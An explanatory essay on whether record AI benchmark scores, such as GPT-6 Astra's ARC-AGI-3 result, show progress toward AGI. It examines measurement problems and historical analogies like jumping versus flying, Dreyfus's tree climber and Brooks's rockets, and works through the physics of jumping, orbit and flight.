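# How to judge whether an AI capability is a stepping stone toward a goal: jump height, flight and the limits of the analogy

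## From a better score to a nearer goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the loosest common sense, is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody can measure how close we are to such a system. Researchers instead compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a new system beats the old scores, its developers and many commentators conclude that AGI has come closer, but critics reply that it may not have.

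A dispute in September 2026 follows this pattern. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, was more cautious. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that ARC Prize does not claim Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found the system impressive but did not accept the score as proof of AGI, and wanted to know how robust the new ability is. Harsher critics routinely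 answer such news by saying that people who learn to jump higher are no nearer to flying.

Both camps can accept the number. They part over an inference from it:

1. The score rose.
2. The score tracks an ability.
3. The goal needs more of that ability.
4. Nothing else that is hard is missing.
5. So the goal is nearer.

Whether the score really rose depends on whether the testers compared like with like. A higher score may show a more general ability or may reflect only skill at that test, since, as Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, success alone doesn't show how a problem was solved. The jumping comparison challenges the claim that the goal needs more of the same ability. To judge that claim, one has to know what makes a partial result a stepping stone, meaning a result that makes the goal easier to reach than it would have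 been without it. Someone who claims that nothing else hard is missing has to know how much progress is still needed and whether the present method has a ceiling, a level it cannot pass however much people improve it. Anyone who predicts a date for reaching the goal also needs to know what a run of past gains lets us predict.

People usually leave premise 4 unstated, and its importance depends on what "nearer" means. Suppose the goal needs two abilities, A and B, and A improves. Less work remains, so in one sense the goal is nearer even while B is missing. But if "nearer" means "due sooner", improving A helps only if A was delaying the goal. If B will take twenty years and A three, and separate teams are working on each, finishing A in one year doesn't change when the goal is reached.

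### How a system gets its score

The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule for combining the results into one score, such as the fraction completed. Some tasks have a single right answer that a program can check, while others need a rubric. For a benchmark of everyday errands announced in November 2026, OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people and had about 100 users write down tasks and the criteria for completing them properly, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. ARC Prize also counts actions. To set a human baseline, it had about 500 members of the public play its games and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it.

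A score belongs to more than the model. Guoping Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, writes it as

S(F; B, Π, T, C),

where F is the method under test, B the benchmark, Π the evaluation protocol, T the way the developers tuned and selected the method, and C the resources they allowed it. Leave out any of the last three and two scores can look comparable when they are not. Astra gives a neat illustration. ARC Prize ran it through two harnesses, a harness being the software that shows a model the task and passes back its moves. At maximum reasoning effort Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when the harness also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The model was the same; the protocol changed.

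A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so there is no long trend line to draw, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Measurement becomes difficult even before scores reach the maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of software task they can complete, measured in human working time. To bracket a model's ability, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody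 could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. By November, METR's own staff, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting in the same headline that models were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Hill-climbing means making whatever small changes raise a chosen score. The name comes from the picture of a walker in fog who takes every upward step and so reaches the top of some hill, perhaps a low one. Much good engineering works this way, but it becomes a problem when the changes fit the test and little else. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing" for figures that shifted around Astra's launch. Live Science explains the word as rerunning an evaluation under slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets to get the highest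 score. A test can lose its value without anyone cheating. Qiu describes how a whole community gradually adapts its methods to the quirks of a test set by publishing results, watching leaderboards and keeping what works, even though each team has formally held that test set out.

### Nearer to which goal?

Suppose a model used to process six in ten insurance claims correctly and now processes nine in ten. This may bring a firm most of the way to automating that job, but it may be almost no progress toward a machine that matches a person at any intellectual task. Similarly, chess programs learned to win by searching a tree of moves and counter-moves, which brought general intelligence hardly any closer. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence.

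Even automating a job requires more than most benchmarks test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to reading METR's chart of lengthening software tasks as a forecast of mass replacement of office workers. He relies on differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every answer, and no task involves dealing with other agents. These differences show that success on METR's tasks is not enough to replace office workers. But they don't support his conclusion that the chart is almost no evidence about replacement, because a system that fails at such tidy tasks would be unlikely to manage the untidy ones.

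Definitions of AGI disagree in this way. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Roitblat requires a general intelligence to cover the full range of human problem solving, including finding and framing the problem, which he thinks people still do for the machines.

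Astra's puzzle record is stronger evidence under some of these definitions than others. Under ARC Prize's definition it is direct evidence, because the games test learning and Astra, with the more generous harness, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions, however, that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the world. The record provides little evidence under OpenAI's definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, its benchmark of occupational tasks. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its version of that benchmark, Astra ranked well below the place its predecessor had held, according to Live Science. Business Standard sees progress on autonomy, the other half of the Charter's wording, because Astra operates a computer better and faster than the model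 before it. Under Roitblat's definition the evidence is mixed. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover the goal, which is a small piece of framing, but a designer has already fixed both the goal and the available moves.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "AGI" to cover both generality and level of ability. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that these are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general. On his view, Astra can only be an advance beyond AGI, not a step toward it.

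Continued argument over whether AGI has arrived does not show that it hasn't, because people with incompatible definitions would still disagree about a system that met one of them. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu in 2026, takes the disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, on the ground that a real crossing of the threshold would end it. It is more useful to ask for a definition and enough evidence. *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, in Diario TI, reports that when Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither.

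### Benchmark, method and problem

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in image processing, where it is easier to see. Qiu's August 2026 paper distinguishes three things that researchers in that field call progress. Benchmark progress is a better value of some metric on a fixed dataset under a fixed protocol. Method progress is a better technique under stated conditions. Problem progress is a better understanding or solution of the real problem across the conditions in which people need it solved. Benchmark progress can be evidence of method progress, and method progress can contribute to problem progress, but neither link is guaranteed.

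A benchmark score can improve without a better method. Researchers measure the fidelity of a restored image in decibels, and a team may gain 0.1 dB through more training data, more computing power or tuning for the test. If the team does not report this, readers will credit the new technique with a gain it did not produce.

A method can improve without bringing the problem closer to a solution. To train software that brightens dark photographs, researchers often take a well-exposed picture X, darken it by formula, add noise, and train the network to recover X from the result Y. Under squared error, the best answer to an input y is the average of the originals that could have produced it, E[X | Y = y]. That average depends on how the pairs were made. An artificially darkened picture still holds most of the original information in altered form, but in a real night scene the sensor caught too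 few photons or clipped the highlights, so some of the information never reached the file. The best estimator for the training pairs is therefore generally wrong for real night photographs, even if the network keeps getting better at undoing the darkening formula. Qiu concludes that neither unlimited network capacity nor perfect optimisation can fix this.

Problem progress can also leave the benchmark untouched. Super-resolution is the task of recovering fine detail from a coarse image. Write the camera as an operator A that turns a scene X into a photograph AX. For any detail v that the camera cannot register, Av = 0, and therefore

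A(X + v) = AX.

Two different scenes can produce the same photograph, so a network can't determine from that photograph which scene was there. It can only estimate the scene from what such scenes usually look like. Other researchers addressed this ambiguity directly by combining several handheld frames. Small movements of the hand shift the view slightly between frames, which supplies measurements that a single frame lacks. A standard benchmark in this field can't measure the benefit of these extra frames, because it shrinks finished high-resolution photographs by a fixed formula and provides only one small image of each.

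Qiu offers these cases as an argument, supported by an audit of well-known datasets, but does not measure how often the three kinds of progress diverge in practice. He also orders the claims that a result might support: that the system got the score, that it beat its rivals under matched conditions, that the new idea caused the gain, that the gain survives a change of conditions, and that the real problem is closer to being solved. A leaderboard normally establishes at most the first two. People who conclude from a record score that AGI is nearer skip from the first of these claims to the last, and the problem they are judging is harder to state than the one in photography. An engineer can write down what a camera loses, but Roitblat counts general intelligence among the ill-structured problems, for which nobody can specify the moves or check whether a given move brought the solution closer.

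### Fast, well aimed, close

"AI is advancing" can mean that the field is moving fast, that it is moving in the right direction, or that the goal is close.

The best numbers are for speed. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez qualifies this in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writing that progress is twice as fast, at least on the kinds of task that people can easily measure.

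In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues from this that recursive self-improvement (RSI), the stage at which AI systems design their own successors without human help, may be close. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI perhaps less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. Faster progress isn't enough to show that the goal is near. Time left is distance divided by speed, so doubling the speed halves the time, whether from twenty years to ten or from two years to one, and we can't tell which from the speed alone. The calculation also assumes that points on the index measure distance toward the goal. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores don't measure this, and that they are useful for loose rankings and milestones but give poor support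 to statements such as "more than halfway".

The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* raises the most sweeping doubt about whether large language models are moving toward AGI. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that the models have made no progress on any of them. If that is right, they are improving quickly but not toward AGI. The claim is hard to reconcile with a model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. A defender of the post could answer that the model learns this efficiently only after training on an enormous body of text. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach makes a similar complaint in Musser's article, where he argues that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet first. So even the direction of progress depends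 on which kind of learning AGI requires.

A single release can also improve in one way and get worse in another. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in late November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's reading, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

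Judging how close a goal is requires some idea of what remains to be done. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from about late 2024, compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, and also to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems about to sweep the Games until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or wrestled. The essay's point was that people test AI on what is easy to test, and so miss the difficulties in tasks that no system is yet in a position to attempt, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds or troubleshooting a struggling team. One reader objected in the comments that several of these examples show a lack of access rather than of intelligence, because a system given the team's email and chat history might do the troubleshooting well. Another agreed that the untested tasks make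 timelines hard to predict, but would not conclude from this that AGI is far off. That seems right, because difficulties nobody has seen yet could take a long or a short time to overcome.

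## The comparison with jumping and flying, and where it fails

Analogies like the remark about jumping higher are almost as old as AI research. In each, somebody keeps improving on a measure that seems to show progress toward a goal, but the goal stays out of reach. The jumping version has no clear author, but several of the others do, and those authors were making different complaints.

### Trees, chickens, skyscrapers and Everest

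Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of early AI research, defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. In a December 1965 paper, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that by this definition anyone who climbs a tree is making progress toward the Moon.

Dreyfus used the tree-climbing comparison for decades. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a version with a monkey, which Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) quotes one from 1992 in which the climber reports steady progress "all the way to the top of the tree". The mistake, which Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, is to treat an early success as proof that the remaining steps are of the same kind. He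 took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had seen early successes in machine translation mislead his colleagues.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes this the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they assume the whole field has moved that much closer to general intelligence. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone had announced as a step toward something much larger. Deep Blue's chess search did not grow into a general system, but GPT-3 was one of the models that led to GPT-6 Astra. The people who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence therefore have a better case now than they had in 2021, although OpenAI added many new training techniques along the way.

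The linguist Noam Chomsky used the comparison with flying against another opponent, researchers who were trying to teach human language to apes. *Chimp Talk Debate* (Johnson, 1995) reports that he compared such work to teaching people to fly by flapping their arms. In *On the Myth of Ape Language*, an e-mail interview from 2007 and 2008, Cucchiaro suggested that apes sign about as well as small children who are starting to speak, so if the children have language, the apes do too. Chomsky answered that, by the same reasoning, Olympic high jumpers fly better than newly hatched birds and most chickens.

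Chomsky has also told the story with long jumpers. The blog post *Chickens fly like eagles. Humans don’t fly at all* reports a talk in which he said that people can cover about 30 feet and chickens about 300, while eagles can stay in the air for hours. The blogger objects that the record jump is under 25 feet, but that is the women's record of 7.52 m (24 feet 8 inches). The men's record is 8.95 m (29 feet 4 inches), so Chomsky's figure is a fair rounding. His 300 feet would be an unusually long flight for a chicken, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. The chicken's distance is closer to the athlete's than to the eagle's, even though the chicken and the eagle are both flying and the athlete is jumping.

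David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, wrote that expecting to create AGI without first understanding in detail how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough. In a text that the Oxford Martin School published in the same period, he claimed that research on AGI had made no progress at all in six decades. He still thought AGI was possible. He holds that the laws of physics guarantee that a computer can do what a brain does, but that nobody yet knows how to write the program.

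The forum post *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* gives that name to the idea that climbing Mount Everest is a good start on a trip to the Moon. The climb does reduce the distance to the Moon, which looks like the key metric. Readers objected almost at once. One described a "Mountaineer's Fallacy Fallacy", committed by people who work directly on the real problem and make no progress, when they should work on related problems until they can see the parts of the real one. Another pointed out that the summit would be an excellent launch site if not for the awkward logistics. Gravity is weaker there, though only by about 0.3%, the air is about a third as dense as at sea level or slightly more, and the latitude is close to Florida's. So the climb would be of some use, but only to somebody who already had a rocket.

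### Three complaints that sound alike

The 1992 version of Dreyfus's analogy is about a limit on height. The climber's method works, but only up to the top of the tree, which is far short of what the goal needs. The skyscraper's defect is its mechanism. Engineers could go on adding floors for a long time, but floors produce no lift at any height. Chomsky's comparison concerns the goal itself. He was saying that flying is not a large amount of jumping, so the question of how close a jumper comes to flying has no sensible answer.

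These complaints need separate evidence, because any of them can be true without the others. A ladder and a staircase work by the same mechanism but have different ceilings. Propellers and jet engines use different machinery toward the same goal, and propellers work poorly near the speed of sound, which matters only if the goal requires going that fast. A goal may also differ in kind from everything that came before it and still depend on the earlier work.

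Deutsch's case relies heavily on a difference in kind between AGI and other programs. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he calls the ability that sets human brains apart "qualitatively different" from every other function of a program. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin conclude from this difference that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, since an AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of an AGI. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he has said that people choose their own motivations and problems, while present systems turn prompts into outputs. He thinks that no test of the kind used on software could detect the change from one to the other.

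Deutsch argued that since humans have the special ability and apes lack it, the recipe for it must lie in the small number of genetic differences between them. A reader in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out a gap in this argument. If intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the fourth makes all the difference and may be small, but it would produce nothing on its own. Deutsch may be right that the last ingredient is unlike the rest, but work on the other three would still have been progress.

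Dreyfus argued in detail for a claim about mechanism. He used a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, which begins with the player noticing an undefended rook. Dreyfus argued that something had drawn the player's attention to that part of the board without his checking every piece in turn, and that he started calculating moves only afterwards. Dreyfus called this calculation "counting out". He thought computers could only count out, so they would do well where that was feasible and fail elsewhere, and he concluded that they were close to that limit.

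The mathematician Seymour Papert, also at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that an engineer who knows how a person finds a move still knows very little about how a machine must find it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did not try to imitate human thinking, but it sometimes used a very simple procedure to get the same results as human intuition.

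Papert also disputed Dreyfus's distinction between checkers, which Dreyfus thought a machine could calculate, and chess, which he thought it could not. In both games, the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with depth. If a checkers position offers about 7 legal moves and a chess position about 30, then looking n moves ahead means examining about 7ⁿ sequences in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess. Since 30 is roughly 7 to the power 1.75, looking six moves ahead in chess takes about as much computation as looking ten or eleven ahead in checkers. Chess is much harder, but by an amount one can calculate. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. At a million sequences a second, examining all 7²⁰ sequences would take about 2,500 years.

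While one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. The loss showed that Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, but it gave little evidence about whether there was one further on, so it settled less than Papert's tone suggests.

Papert's most useful contribution was to distinguish four kinds of barrier that a critic might have in mind. A Turing barrier is absolute, because no finite machine can do the task. A theory barrier comes from what people do not yet know. An economic barrier comes from the cost of carrying out ideas that people already have, and a people barrier comes from a shortage of people able to work on them. A tree that is too short looks like an absolute barrier, and Papert accused Dreyfus of believing in one, though Dreyfus limited his claim to digital computers.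 Deutsch's skyscraper illustrates a theory barrier. The distinction matters for forecasting because money can remove an economic barrier in a few years but cannot remove an absolute one.

### What a jumper lacks

The physics of jumping shows where the analogy gets its force. To raise the body's centre of mass by h = 0.6 m, ignoring air resistance, a person has to leave the ground at

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.6) ≈ 3.4 m/s,

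and then stays in the air for

t = 2v/g ≈ 0.7 s.

Time in the air grows with the square root of jump height, so a jumper must jump four times as high to stay up twice as long. A jump that lasted a minute would need a take-off speed of about 290 m/s and would peak about 4.4 km up.

Legs cannot come near this. A kilogram of muscle can do some tens of joules of work in one contraction. If a fifth of the body is jumping muscle and each kilogram of that muscle delivers 50 joules, the jumper gets 10 joules per kilogram of body mass. Dividing by g gives a rise of about one metre. Training can improve both numbers a little, but jump height still has a strict ceiling, which we can derive without waiting for jumpers to stop improving.

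Flight works differently. In steady level flight a wing has to supply an upward force equal to the weight for as long as the flight lasts:

½ρv²SC = mg,

where ρ is the density of air, v the speed through it, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. For a person and glider of 100 kg together, with 13 m² of wing and C = 1, the speed comes to about 11 m/s. The wing produces the force by pushing air downward, and goes on doing so while it moves. A jumper gets a push from the ground, and the push stops when the feet leave it.

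Height alone doesn't distinguish jumping from flying, because a strong jumper and a weak flier can reach the same height. A better measure is the share of the body's weight that the air supports after take-off. This share is close to zero for an ordinary jumper and one for an eagle in level flight. A young bird that flaps hard and rises ten centimetres already gets some support from the air, which is the reason to group the chicken with the eagle.

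On the better measure, though, jumping and flying are on a scale with intermediate positions. Ski jumpers lean out over their skis and hold them in a V so that the air carries part of their weight, and the best land more than 250 m down the hill. They are both jumping and gliding, in measurable proportions. Chomsky is right that nobody learns to fly by strengthening their legs, but his comparison gives no reason to rule out partial forms of flight.

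### The jump that misses the ground

There is also a way for a jumper to stay up without any wing. Isaac Newton imagined a cannon on a high mountain, firing horizontally with more and more powder. Each shot lands further off. If one ignores the air, there is a speed at which the ball never lands:

v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 m/s,

with R the radius of the Earth in metres. In one second the ball falls 4.9 m. In the same second it travels 7.9 km, and over that distance the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 m as well. A person launched sideways at this speed would come round again every 84 minutes.

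This person is doing what every jumper does, which is to fall freely after a single push. Nothing new has entered the mechanism. The take-off speed is about 2,300 times that of the 0.6 m jump and the energy about 5 million times as great, and at that point a motion that always ended on the ground no longer does. Jumping straight up has a threshold too. Once one allows for gravity weakening with distance, the height reached is

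h = v²R / (2gR − v²).

At low takeoff speeds, the height of a jump is approximately v²/2g, where v is the takeoff speed and g is the gravitational acceleration at Earth's surface. As v approaches √(2gR), about 11.2 km/s for Earth's radius R, the height grows without limit, and a jumper who reaches that speed never falls back to Earth.

So more of the same can sometimes produce a change in kind, contrary to the general principle that many people take from the jumping analogy. Legs still can't launch anyone into orbit, since they can supply about 10 joules per kilogram and orbit takes 31 million. But the case shows that this limit comes from muscle. Launch speed, the quantity the jumper was increasing, had no limit anywhere near what legs can produce, and a different way of producing it would have reached orbit.

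The judgment also depends on the goal. The orbiting jumper stays up longer than any bird, which meets the goal of staying up but not the goal of being held up by air. For a trip to the Moon, jumping is closer than winged flight to the method that works. Wings are useless in space, while a spacecraft gets a large push near the Earth and then coasts most of the way, much as a jumper does.

A comment under the post on mountaineering makes the same point by asking whether anyone has told François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, that scaling up bottle rockets is a great way to get to space. A bottle rocket expels water and a Moon rocket expels hot gas, and the recoil drives both forward. Engineers had to change the fuel, materials and guidance to get from one to the other, but they kept the principle. A record of altitudes over the years would look much the same for people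 climbing taller trees and people building larger bottle rockets, so one has to look at how each gains height to tell them apart.

### How people and animals got into the air

The history of flight is a fair test of the analogy, since people achieved flight and the record is good. It supports the critics less than they might expect. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, began by jumping off a board in his garden with wings on, and a motto associated with him is "from step to jump, from jump to flight." He made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and his fatal crash in 1896, and the best covered about 250 m.

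Lilienthal's jumps were stepping stones because each gave him a moment in the air to learn how wings behave, which had nothing to do with leg strength. He also published measurements of lift, which the Wright brothers used but came to doubt when their gliders lifted less than they had calculated. In 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. Wilbur Wright estimated that year that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in total, and thought this was too little practice to learn to balance a machine. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, a method that gets weaker as the machine gets heavier. His successors replaced this method but continued to make glides and take measurements.

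The work of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, shows how a sensible measure can point to the wrong leader. In 1896 his uncrewed steam-driven models flew for around a kilometre. He then had a full-sized machine built with an outstanding engine of about 52 horsepower. It fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time on 8 December. Nine days later the Wrights flew with about 12 horsepower. Before then, ranking the projects by engine power or by the distance their powered machines had flown would have put Langley well ahead.

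A weak structure and trouble with the launching gear probably brought Langley's machine down before its lack of control could matter. But even after a successful launch, his pilot would have had limited means of steering and no practice, whereas the Wrights had made hundreds of glides and could correct their machine in every direction. Flight required power, and Langley had plenty of it, but lack of power was no longer what was preventing flight, because other engine builders could by then supply enough.

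Papert cited the Wright brothers against Dreyfus for a related reason. He wrote that one of their great contributions was to give up the earlier aim of an inherently stable aircraft and build one unstable enough for a pilot to control. Neither the spectators who cheered nor those who jeered could see this advance in the first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and covered 120 feet, less than half the distance Chomsky said a chicken could fly. Papert concluded that poor performance can hide a large advance, and he accused Dreyfus of missing one in the laboratory. Dreyfus had pointed out that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and they knew that other equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second.

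The Wrights are also an awkward case for Deutsch's skyscraper analogy. They did not understand in detail how a wing works, and a usable mathematical theory of lift for real wings came more than a decade after Kitty Hawk. But they had divided the problem well into wings, power and control, and had measured which shapes worked. Evolution produced flight with no understanding at all, and a participant in the forum discussion of Deutsch's essay observes that it produced human intelligence the same way. Deutsch could reasonably reply that evolution had an enormous amount of time and that AGI may need more theory than aeroplanes did, but the comparison with flight doesn't establish either point.

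Powered flight has evolved four times in animals: in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Most biologists think bats descend from animals that glided between trees. They have long disagreed about how birds began to fly, and still do. One account is that small dinosaurs climbed and glided down, and another is that they ran and leapt with feathered arms. A third is based on young partridges, which beat their half-grown wings to run up steep slopes, so their wings help them before they are large enough for flight. In each account, every stage was useful at the time, and leaping plays a part in more than one of them.

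Neither leaping nor gliding is a reliable sign that flight will follow, even though either may have come before it. Gliding has evolved dozens of times, but nearly all gliding lineages, including those of flying squirrels and flying lizards, have never evolved flapping flight. Fleas are among the best jumpers for their size, and they descend from insects that had wings and lost them. If leaping helped the ancestors of birds evolve flight, it was because they already had feathered limbs that the air could act on.

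### Airplanes, rockets and an unknown gravity well

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI research to the history of flight. He calls the analogy a more sophisticated version of the story that longer and longer ladders will not reach the Moon. In his account, AI researchers from 1956 onward got people into the air in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was the engine with enough power for its weight to make airplanes possible. Airplanes changed war, trade and holidays, and Brooks expects AI to matter as much. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which a century of better airplanes would not achieve because it takes rockets, and they work on different principles.

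This version improves on the tree comparison because it lets a critic accept that present methods are enormously valuable and still doubt that they are the right way to reach one particular goal. It also makes the critic's uncertainty explicit. Brooks writes that nobody knows how deep the gravity well is, meaning that nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve, even with the right principles.

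His illustration repays working through. For a planet of given density, surface gravity grows in proportion to the radius. Orbital speed is √(gR), so it also grows in proportion to the radius. The rocket equation says that to gain a speed Δv with exhaust that leaves at speed u, a rocket must start out heavier than it ends by the factor

e^(Δv/u).

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, reaching orbit from the Earth takes 7.9 km/s and a mass ratio of about 6. On a planet twice as wide the ratio is 36, and on one four times as wide, the largest that Brooks considers, it is about 1,300. The principle works on all three planets, but on the largest, putting a tonne in orbit would take more than a thousand tonnes on the launch pad, even before counting tanks and engines. In Papert's terms this is an economic barrier so high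 that it might as well be absolute. An engineer in 1800 could not have said which of these cases applied to the Earth.

The analogy is weakest where it compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon rather than, say, crossing the ocean, which better airplanes do eventually manage. Brooks gives no argument for this choice in the essay, and openly says that he started with the beliefs and then found an analogy that works. The history he draws on also doesn't fit his timing very well. He is uneasy about predictions of human-level AI within two, three or seven decades, yet people landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wrights first flew.

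A reader commenting on the essay objects that nothing of interest lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas between present AI and a human mind there may be many partial systems, each useful and each a chance to learn something about what a mind is. The commenter prefers a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that the substances of living things required a vital force, and chemists then made more and more complicated ones with no single leap. The commenter grants that useful intermediate systems may mislead people into building longer ladders, but they may also turn out to be parts of the eventual rocket. Aviation, for example, supplied rocketry with light metal structures, gyroscopic instruments and many of its first astronauts.

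Franz tries to avoid the tree climber's mistake by choosing the starting problem carefully. He argues that researchers can't tell a right track from a wrong one because every program that showed some intelligent behaviour failed to generalise. He proposes starting with a program that solves all simple problems of one type, finding the shortest description of a string of data, and then raising the difficulty. Progress is the difficulty up to which the program solves every problem, so it can't be dismissed as a narrow trick. This answers the objection that the mechanism is wrong, provided one accepts his premise that intelligence is fundamentally compression. It doesn't answer the objection about a ceiling, because a method that is fully general on easy problems may become impossibly slow on harder ones.

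### What an analogy can settle

The tree and the jumper do one job perfectly. They refute a form of argument:

1. A certain quantity has increased.
2. Reaching the goal takes a great deal of that quantity.
3. So the goal is nearer.

If the quantity is altitude and the goal is a Moon landing, both premises are true of a man in a tree. He may be a few metres closer, but the conclusion is false in any sense that matters for planning the trip. One such counterexample makes the argument form invalid, whatever the subject. Anyone who reasons from a benchmark score to AGI in this way, without further support, is making a mistake, even if AGI arrives next month.

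But an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. The builder of bottle rockets who reasoned "we went higher, so we are closer to space" used the same bad form and was right. To conclude from the analogy that AI is not approaching AGI, the critic has to add the premise that AI resembles the climber, rather than the rocket builder, in whatever makes the climb futile. The analogy can't establish that premise. The comparison feels conclusive because we know how tall trees grow, how far away the Moon is and what it takes to get there, but we don't yet know what it takes to reach AGI.

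The existence of an apt analogy isn't evidence either. Whether AGI is far off or close, a clever critic can find a comparison in which effort leads nowhere, and an enthusiast can answer with Newton's cannon. If an analogy is equally easy to find in both cases, finding one should not change anyone's estimate. Brooks admits that the belief came before the analogy, as it usually does on both sides.

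To use the analogy well, a critic has to identify the missing ability that corresponds to the wing. Dreyfus did this when he said that good chess required a way of noticing what matters that digital computers could not have. People could test his claim, and it turned out to be wrong for chess. Deutsch says the missing ability is choosing one's own problems, but he denies that any test of software could detect it. This makes his skyscraper analogy hard to refute and equally hard to use for judging a new result.

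## What makes a result a stepping stone

A result is a stepping stone if it makes the goal easier to reach than it would have been had nobody obtained the result. The result need not resemble the goal or earn a high score. It can help in three different ways, and it can also look like progress without helping.

A result may become part of the final solution. Vacuum tubes were used in the first electronic computers, but they came out of research on electricity and radio waves, according to *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Someone in 1910 who measured progress toward computers by the speed of calculating machines would have had no reason to count the vacuum tube as progress.

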